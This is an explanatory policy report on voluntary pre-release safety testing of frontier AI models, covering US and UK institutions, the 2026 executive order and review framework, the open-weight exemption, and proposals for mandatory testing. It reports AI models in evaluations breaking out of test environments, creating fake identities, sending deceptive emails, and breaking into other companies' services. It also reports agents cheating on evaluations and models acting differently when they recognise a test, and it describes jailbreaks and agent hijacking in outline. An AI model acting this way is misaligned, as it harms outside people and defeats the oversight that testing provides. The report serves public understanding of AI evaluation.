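# Whether voluntary safety testing can keep pace with frontier AI, and what happens when it is scaled back

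## How voluntary testing of frontier AI models works

Pre-release testing of frontier AI models measures what the most capable AI systems can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold before outside users get access. In the United States and the United Kingdom, this testing is mostly voluntary for the companies that build the models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others test their own models and let government institutes and independent organisations examine them. The arrangement dates from 2023 and 2024. Models have become much stronger since then, and in 2026 governments, developers and their critics argued over whether voluntary testing can keep up, and over the consequences of cutting it back or leaving some models out.

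A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2024 would not qualify now. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, and that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also develop frontier models.

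Models also differ in how people can access them. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns an input into an output, and then run or modify the model. If a test misses a problem in a closed model, the developer can still add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and the law and policy journal Just Security points out that anyone who has the weights can run it without restrictions or alter it for malicious purposes.

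### From training to release

When a closed model finishes training, the developer's own staff test it first, and they have usually been testing earlier snapshots of it for weeks. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and much of the in-house testing is done to find out whether the model has any of those capabilities.

Outside evaluators come next. The developer typically gives them a connection to the model on its own servers, for a period known as the testing window. Which version they get makes a large difference. A model in its public form will refuse to help with a cyberattack, and the refusal hides whether it could have helped. Developers therefore often hand the US government's testing centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National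 Security Testing*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre.)

Capability tests focus on a few dangerous areas. In cybersecurity, evaluators test whether a model can find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them, and automate the steps of an attack. In biology and chemistry, they test skills such as predicting and designing biological molecules. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists both kinds of work among the centre's current activities. Some studies measure "uplift", or how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. In autonomy tests, evaluators give the model tools and a goal, then record how long and complicated a job it can finish without help.

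In one such test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and switched off their classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous cyber activity. The models went beyond the test environment, creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails to real people, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, though it traced them to a few connected behaviours. Evaluators learned something they could not have learned with the safeguards on, but they also exposed outsiders to the models' behaviour. AISI built new network controls and real-time monitoring in response.

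Tests of safeguards measure how hard it is to make a model do something harmful that it is capable of doing. Evaluators need the safeguards in place for these tests. They try "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. They also try to hijack agents (models that act through software tools), for instance by planting instructions in a web page that an agent will read.

The evaluators then report to the developer, who may fix problems and ask for a retest. Developers usually publish a system card at launch describing the model's tests and results. The company's executives decide whether to release the model fully, limit its release or withhold it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the decision alarmed officials in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Trump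 signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

### What a failed attempt proves

If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into networks of that kind. Evaluators learn much less when it fails, because they may have written poor instructions, given the model weak tools or stopped too early. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved differently, a problem called evaluation awareness.

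Even with a perfect set-up, evaluators can miss attacks that an agent is able to carry out. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success on each attempt at an attack, and the evaluators run it 100 times. The chance that they see no success is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts should expect about ten successes. In general, when *n* independent attempts all fail, evaluators can rule out with 95 per cent confidence only success rates above roughly 3/*n*. That bound applies only to the tasks, tools and instructions they tried, and users will later try others.

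Safeguard tests have the same weakness. In June 2026, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak for two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that were already on the market. Any testing before release had either missed the jailbreak or not led anyone to fix it.

Positive results also need checking, because an agent may appear to solve a task by finding the answer online or exploiting a bug in the scoring. This problem is common enough that the US centre has a research post titled "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". Evaluators can usually tell whether this happened by reading the record of what the agent did, but no similar check can prove that an agent that failed a task is incapable of it. They can only try harder, with more attempts and better tools, which takes time and skilled people. This is why the length of the testing window and the version of the model matter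 so much in the disputes over testing.

### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the voluntary testing of frontier AI models. They have the longest access to a model, the most computing power and full knowledge of how they trained it, but they also have a commercial interest in releasing it.

Two government bodies lead the outside testing. The UK's AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

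Independent organisations also test models. METR, a Californian nonprofit, specialises in testing how much AI agents can do on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for deception and other signs that a model is pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Commercial firms do this work too. One of them, Irregular, ran a cybersecurity evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in which a configuration error gave the model internet access, and the model broke into another company's service. None of these organisations can demand access, so they can test only what a developer agrees to show them.

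### What "voluntary" means

In voluntary testing, the developer chooses whether to submit a model. If it does, it negotiates with the evaluator over which version to test, for how long, with what tools, and with how much information about the model's training. Saying that an evaluator "tested the model before release" can therefore mean that it had five days with a heavily filtered model or a month with an unfiltered one.

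Nothing in the public descriptions of CAISI's agreements requires either side to publish results. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that had not been released. The Associated Press found that the centre has since stopped publishing its research. Developers also decide whether to act on the results. NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so a company can release a model even after an evaluator reports a serious problem.

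Law plays a larger role in some other places. California has a transparency law for frontier developers, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines its first year. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. AISI's testing in Britain is voluntary, although Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, consider the government's role there more institutionalised than in the United States (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

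It is harder to say how free companies are in practice to decline testing. Levi and colleagues found no penalty in US policy for a company that stays out, but warned that it might be less likely to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Events in June 2026 suggested stronger pressure. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter after hearing of the Amazon jailbreak. According to an article in the national security outlet War on the Rocks, which relied on Bloomberg's account of the unpublished letter, it required a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The models went off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Two weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners and said the government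 had asked for this. It launched the model broadly on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the launch.

The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group firmly opposed to the administration, concludes that the system is voluntary in name only and amounts to licensing. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank that otherwise has little in common with the Center, also speaks of "de facto licensing". They have a point about the pressure, because a company in 2026 had good reason to fear refusing a government request. But it had no legal duty to let anyone test its model. The government used export controls against models that were already public, after a safeguard failed, and nobody had compelled Anthropic to submit those models for testing beforehand.

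### The American arrangements up to June 2026

In 2023 the Biden White House got leading developers to promise to test their systems before release. An executive order that year led to the US AI Safety Institute, which announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

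In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the title and making it industry's main point of contact in government. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie saw the core mission continuing under a new name, while others expected a turn from safety towards speeding up AI. Testing continued. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed for testing in classified settings. A spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in force on updated terms, which brought the number of developers with standing arrangements to five.

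Four weeks later President Trump created a second channel. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed the alarm over Mythos Preview. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days. Under the order's terms, none of this gives the government authority to impose a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

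The 30-day review period was a compromise. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the order, the 30 days run up to the model's release to "other trusted partners", a group that the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe the 30 days as running up to public release.

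The Federation of American Scientists criticized the choice of the NSA in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objecting that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch errors. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered. The order gives CAISI no decision-making role. Officials need only consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST.

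### The August 2026 framework

An unnamed official told Axios that the White House finished the framework on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. According to Forlini's sources, White House staff went through the terms on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

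The administration has classified the cyber benchmarks but not, as far as anyone has reported, the framework itself. It simply chose not to publish it. Three unnamed sources told Axios, for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, that it had no plans to do so, and the text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders could not establish about it. The order is public, so the 30-day maximum, the classified benchmarks and the NSA's role are certain. Everything in the following list comes from unnamed sources, mostly those of Axios in *Scoop*:

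- The framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- It excludes open models, and adds that nothing in it should restrict them once they are out. Some observers think this will help companies that are trying to catch up with the leaders.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
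- Developers should submit models that are close to launch. Early versions are not what the government wants.
- During the review the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- "Employees" have limited access to the models in that period.

Reporters have corroborated some of these points better than others. Nolan had a separate source for the lack of clear definitions, and sources also told Nolan that the framework leaves out open-weight models. For the limit on employees, Nolan relied on Axios, which did not specify whose employees it meant. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model for up to 30 days. Earlier proposals mostly neglected internal use, which had become a pressing concern after an unreleased OpenAI model played a part in a break-in at Hugging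 Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the limit applies only to government reviewers, it is an ordinary precaution against leaks and would not restrict internal use.

The scope is also uncertain because the benchmarks in the June order cover only cyber capabilities, whereas "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. CAISSI already tests for this, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the new review adds to that work, repeats it or gradually replaces it.

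The government can still test open-weight models, but the test may come after anyone can download them. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published an assessment of it later.

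## The case for voluntary testing, with more resources or a narrower scope

The White House's August 2026 framework kept government review voluntary and excluded open-weight models. Both choices have serious defenders. Some accept voluntary testing but think the government has given it too few resources. They argue that evaluators need more time, computing power, access and shared equipment, and could get all of these without a new legal duty on developers. Others want review limited to closed models because they think reviewers waste effort, or do harm, when they take on models they cannot usefully review.

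### Supplying what evaluators lack

Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI capabilities are growing quickly but the capacity to check them is not. Jake Taylor, who now runs a company called Axiomatic AI, helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, and his article is partly an account of what his own team got wrong. He thinks one part worked, a consortium that more than 200 organisations joined at launch. It developed norms on child safety, defence against biological threats and tracing the origin of synthetic media, which then spread through the industry. In his view, the mistake was that evaluators did not work inside and alongside the AI companies, because a small team had neither the money nor the access to do so.

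Taylor uses a comparison from chipmaking to explain why position matters. Testing a finished silicon wafer can show a manufacturer only that it failed, while measuring it after each step shows which step went warong while there is still time to fix it. Evaluators of frontier models mostly test finished products, which ship about every six months.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits his point. An OpenAI system got into the company's infrastructure while OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and blocked it, but OpenAI took another five days to realise that its own test was the source. A government review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. An outside evaluator working with the team that ran the test might have noticed the problem sooner.

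Taylor wants CAISI (as it was then called) to publish a "public tier" of tests alongside the classified ones, starting in the fields where the consortium already has working groups. Taylor also wants Congress to pay for evaluators embedded with the developers, and federal agencies to try out purchasing rules that require suppliers to show what they checked, how, and with how much uncertainty. NIST has run a scheme of this kind for cryptographic products since 1995, and Taylor credits it with creating the market for trustworthy ones.

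The purchasing rule achieves much of what a legal mandate would. A developer could still refuse the tests, but it would lose the sale. The pressure this creates depends on how much the developer wants federal customers. Taylor calls the rule the fastest lever available, and notes that agencies also buy the AI assistants built into ordinary office software, so the rule could reach well beyond specialised defence systems.

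Public tests could show an adversary what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this issue long ago, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them for that reason. The comparison works better for testing methods than for test questions. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works because its security depends on a secret key. But published test questions can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can train the model to do well on them, so its score can rise even if its ability or safety hasn't changed.

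Taylor's best example avoids this problem. An OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that anyone can download and check by machine in minutes. A wrong proof fails the check even if the problem was known in advance. But there is no comparable automatic check for whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and Taylor accepts that verification in biotechnology, engineering and defence is well behind. A public tier in those fields would probably need published methods and a stock of unpublished questions.

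### Using the testing window to prepare defences

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) made a more limited proposal. It appeared in the legal publication Lawfare on 5 May, four weeks before President Trump's executive order. Kevin Frazier directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, was then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. By July he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

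Ball and Frazier favour a voluntary system partly because they doubt that the president could impose a mandatory one. The likeliest legal basis for compulsion is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden used it in a 2023 order requiring AI testing, which Trump rescinded in 2025. The Act lets the government give its own contracts priority, subsidise the production of critical goods and collect information from companies, though lawmakers meant the last power mainly for finding weak points in supply chains. Ball and Frazier conclude that none of these powers clearly covers making a company hand over a model. They also dismiss two other statutes because using them would require interpretations that courts would probably reject.

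This argument is about existing law, which Congress could change. It also left out export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic a month later.

Their alternative uses powers that agencies already have:

1. A developer whose model has materially new capabilities gives it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release.
2. CAISI runs evaluations whose methods are public, to find out whether the model would expose critical infrastructure, governments or companies to cyberattack.
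3. If it would, CAISI tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps organisations defend their networks.
4. CISA's director decides whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the legal condition for using a federal emergency fund.
5. The fund pays for work such as finding and fixing weaknesses in the networks of those most exposed.

The government does not approve or block the model at any step. Ball and Frazier want to shorten developers' head start over everyone else, because a developer may know what its model can do weeks or months before a hospital or a county election office can prepare. They cite AISI's finding that Mythos could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours.

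The fourth step looks doubtful. Before a release, officials would know that attacks were more likely but not who would attack whom, and it is unclear whether this counts as a "specific" incident. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model with strong hacking skills would probably qualify as a significant incident. Two or three weeks is also a short time to repair the networks of many small organisations, even if the money is available.

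Trump's order set a voluntary period of up to 30 days, longer than they had asked for. It also departed from their plan by giving the central role to the NSA instead of CAISI and by making the benchmarks secret. A company outside the process therefore cannot check the government's findings or run the same tests on its own model beforehand.

### What cooperation gets, and what it costs

Ball and Frazier expect developers to agree to this out of self-interest, since no company wants to read that it skipped federal testing and that cyberattacks followed. They imagine that, days before the November elections, a developer releases a model that is strong at hacking. Losing candidates could blame it for tampering, and the company would struggle to rebut them. A short government test would give the company some protection. Ball and Frazier also tell developers that voluntary testing is their best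 chance of avoiding compulsory testing, so the scheme relies partly on the prospect of a mandate.

Supporters of cooperation also believe it gives evaluators better access. A law can oblige a company to deliver a model, but it is much harder to draft one that obliges engineers to explain how they trained it, prepare a version without refusals, help a visitor get the tools working, or mention an odd result from last week. A company that expects the government to use its disclosures against it will have its lawyers provide the minimum. For this reason, Ball and Frazier want CISA to handle information about models as carefully as it handles reports of software flaws from private researchers, so that developers don't decide that cooperation leads to leaks. Taylor's embedded evaluators would depend on the same trust, perhaps even more, because they would see unfinished work.

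The administration has made a similar choice. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September 2026 the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

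Some evidence supports the claim about access. Developers have provided CAISI with models whose safeguards were reduced or removed, though no statute required it, which shows that cooperation can get evaluators deep access. Whether compulsion would get them less is a guess, because the United States has never had compulsory testing of frontier models.

Critics object that an evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill cannot risk being severe. An evaluator who publishes a damaging result may get less time to test next time, or a more restricted version of the model, or no invitation. Even honest evaluators can learn which findings cause trouble and word their reports accordingly.

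Taylor makes a version of this objection himself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Frontier developers would pay for it, and it would test models that they volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor complains that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured, but his own evaluators would sit there too. He would say the difference is that Congress would fund his teams and outsiders could repeat the published tests.

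That answers part of the objection. Congress can fund computing power, shared tools and more staff for CAISI. But as long as testing is voluntary, developers decide whether evaluators get time with an unreleased model or information about how it was trained. Evaluators would most fear losing these two kinds of access.

The record so far is mixed. AISI reported what Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did in its July tests, although this embarrassed both companies and AISI itself, and AISI had no legal power over either company. CAISSI, which has far less money, no longer publishes its research. Two institutions are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a voluntary evaluator with enough money and political backing can be blunt even without legal powers.

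### Oktenli's case for leaving open weights out

Two days after officials described the framework to industry, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, defended the exemption in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He begins by arguing that a government evaluator can test a closed model as one defined object under controlled conditions, because its developer controls the model, its safeguards, the servers it runs on and when customers get it.

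Users start changing an open-weight model as soon as it is released. They fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), quantize it (store the weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware), and connect it to tools. Oktenli expects one release to lead to thousands of variants, and thinks a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days.

He infers that review would do harm as well as waste effort. He warns of a "misleading government-approved glow", because people would still treat the model as officially tested when they were using something the government had never seen.

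Oktenli's next premise is that a large company can absorb months of legal and compliance work, while a small American developer or a university group cannot, and that China would gain from any policy that made American open models slower, more expensive or less predictable to release. He directs this premise at mandatory testing, which he thinks would turn into licensing, but the framework is voluntary and its review lasts 30 days at most. The premise therefore counts against including open models only if the review is compulsory in practice. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report by Ramkumar (2026), gives some support for that, because it reports industry executives saying that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up afterwards.

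Oktenli also thinks open weights improve security. Independent researchers can inspect an open-weight model and reproduce one another's findings. A power company can run it on its own machines without sending sensitive data to a supplier, and a defence agency can adapt it without depending on one company's policies or finances.

Finally, he argues that evaluators should test the system that someone actually runs, including its tools, its permissions and the operator's controls. In his words, a model in an online repository has only "possibilities", while an agent with passwords, a browser, the ability to run code and a connection to a live network has "authority", and he wants the government to focus on such agents. He points out that the summer's worst incidents, at Hugging Face and in AISI's tests, involved closed models, and he blames the way their developers and evaluators contained them.

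He would still have the government encourage open-weight developers to publish capability evaluations that others can repeat, details of training and fine-tuning, and file fingerprints that let users confirm which version they have. He also thinks the government should say publicly which kinds of capability concern it, while keeping the benchmarks secret.

Oktenli's case is strongest against a review that ends in a seal of approval. It is weaker on practical matters, because he does not explain who would test the high-risk deployments or what would lead an operator with bad intentions to submit one. He also concludes that capability should trigger scrutiny, which is hard to reconcile with an exemption based on how a developer distributes its model. An open model with the hacking skills of Mythos would warrant scrutiny under that principle but would be exempt from the review. MacCarthy (2026)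 argued the opposite a week later in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* gives a different reason to doubt that controls on individual models work. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a limited release through a programme called Glasswing. Within weeks, the paper reports, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same code by running several older open-weight models together. If so, restricting Mythos did not keep its capability out of others' hands. But the firms knew where Mythos had succeeded, which makes a search easier. The finding also does not clearly favour the exemption, because if freely available models can together do what Mythos does, evaluators have more reason to test them in combination.

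### The July letter and the officials' reasons

Industry had campaigned for open weights before the exemption became known. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia hosts. They included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon and later OpenAI.

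Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories want startups, universities and established firms to be able to build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They expect this to increase competition, and they want customers to own what they build and not be tied to one supplier. On safety, they concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength. They add that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

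Many signatories stand to profit. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was the clearest public sceptic. But OpenAI also makes its money from closed models and signed, so commercial interest does not explain every signature.

The letter is often useful to people who defend the exemption, but it does not discuss pre-release testing. The signatories oppose bans and "premature restrictions" on open weights, and a voluntary test before release is neither. Willison reads the letter as a response to the risk that the government would ban or limit open models over safety, which is a reasonable fear after its action against Fable 5. The signatories also ask for public investment in shared evaluation frameworks, which is close to Taylor's request.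 A company could sign the letter and support a voluntary review of its own open models without contradicting itself.

In August, when the White House had not commented on the exemption, Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested two motives for it. The first is that a safety review achieves little if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. The second is that the administration wants more American open models to compete with cheap Chinese ones. An earlier interview gives the second some support, as Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source". Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, saw the framework as part of the administration's wider effort to limit security risks without regulating so heavily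 that the country loses the technology race to China.

Lobbying may have contributed to the exemption. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and the Commerce Secretary in the week before officials presented the framework, and Axios reported that Nvidia staff took part in the meetings about it. No one has shown that this led to the exemption, and the White House adviser David Sacks already publicly supported open weights. Smaller open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

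### Whether the exemption has changed

Officials treated the exemption as provisional from the start. At the 4 August meeting, they told industry representatives that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative news site the Daily Signal.

A week later a White House official went further in an interview with WIRED, summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech, 2026). The official expected the framework to cover open models within months, once they reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials gave WIRED a mainly commercial reason. If only closed models could get the government's approval, businesses might avoid open ones, even cheaper ones, and American companies would then have less reason to build them.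 The officials admitted privately that a test of up to 30 days could also slow open models down.

Oktenli and these officials both assume that customers will treat a government test as a seal of approval. He concludes that open models should stay out of testing because the seal would mislead people, but the officials saw that staying out could hurt the models he wants to protect.

The official's condition was close to being met. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so by that estimate an open model would match it between August and November 2026. GPT-5.6 launched in July, so its open equivalent would arrive between November and February. However, most of the strongest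 open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to volunteer for an American review.

By early December 2026 the administration had announced no extension. The framework is still unpublished, and in mid-October Conner still listed which models it covers as an open question, so the administration could have changed the terms without saying so. Industry does not seem to consider the matter settled. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

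### Where the two views part

People who want to repair voluntary testing and people who want to narrow it argue over the exemption, but they agree on several other points. Neither group wants licensing. Taylor and Oktenli both want evaluations that outsiders can repeat, and both think the government learns too little from a single test just before release. With enough money, a government could add measurements both while the developer is still building the model, as Taylor wants, and after someone has connected it to tools and given it permissions, as Oktenli wants.

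They disagree about what a test before release is for. Ball and Frazier treat it as a warning, mainly for people who defend networks and need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. That purpose is the same for open and closed models, and Ball and Frazier don't distinguish between them. If CAISSI finds that an open model can break into hospital networks, hospitals need to know before the release, and the warning stays useful after users begin modifying the model.

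Oktenli treats the test as a certificate, which has to describe the model people will use. He thinks a certificate for an open-weight model would soon fail to do that. This objection is strong if the government lets companies advertise their results, but much weaker if it privately tells CISA which flaws to fix first. The White House has not published the framework, so nobody outside the process can tell which kind of test it has set up.

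## The cases for compulsory testing and for relying on other safeguards

Voluntary testing fails if the developer of a dangerous model declines to take part, or takes part and then ignores the results. Some critics therefore want Congress to make testing mandatory. Others doubt that testing before release can be the main safeguard, even if it is mandatory. They would rely more on monitoring models in use, lawsuits against developers whose models do harm, or testing during training.

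### Why some developers want a law

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for a testing law, which would bind them. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the same month that President Trump's executive order should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

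The main argument for compulsory testing is that a developer who holds back a model loses ground to rivals who don't, so each may release sooner than it would if all of them had to wait. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal waiting period before a developer could use a significantly more capable frontier model to help build the next one. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 for itself, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Reuters saw the gap as a sign of the pressure AI companies face from investors and rivals.

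A law would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covered, but it would not bind developers in China. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei puts them no more than six to twelve months behind the American leaders in most cases. Amodei thinks this lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

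### Four proposals for compulsory testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in autumn 2025. The bill would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment before deployment (Knapp, 2026, *Congress needs an AI framework now*). The Department of Energy would run the programme, and a developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model.

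OpenAI's proposal of 2 June 2026, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the centre had the expertise and staff. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and recommend changes. It could not approve or block the release. That decision would rest with the developer, which would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

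Anthropic (2026) set out its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days later. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make any of these worse. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see their unredacted risk reports and their most capable models and publish a review. Because developers might seek out a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

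Amodei's November plan is broader. According to Parekh's summary, developers would have to assess a model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally. The plan would make testing mandatory and allow internal training, as well as releases, to be blocked. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

| Proposal | Who tests | When | Who can stop a release |
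|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Before deployment | The law bars developers that refuse to take part |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Before public release | Only the developer |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | Regularly, with risk reports at least every six months | An agency or a court, depending on the option Congress chooses |
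| Amodei's November plan | Government or licensed third parties | Risk assessment from the start of training; testing before release | The testing authority, which could also block training |

OpenAI's version requires only that developers undergo testing. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause commentary for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that "mandatory" here comes close to "advisory". Companies would still face some pressure, since few would want to release a model despite a published government warning. Khan thinks this is workable for most of the framework but is the weakest part of the design for the worst risks, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

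A less obvious gap in Anthropic's framework is that it does not require an evaluator to clear each model before launch. It lists ways for an agency to "block or deter" unsafe models, including fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use, but it presents these as options for lawmakers. An evaluator reviewing a six-monthly report might find the danger when the model already had millions of users, and the agency could then stop the developer's next model more easily than the current one.

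None of the four is law. AI bills were still in committee in December 2026, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). When a new Congress convenes in January, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, but the question was very general, so the poll is weak evidence of support for giving the government power to block a release.

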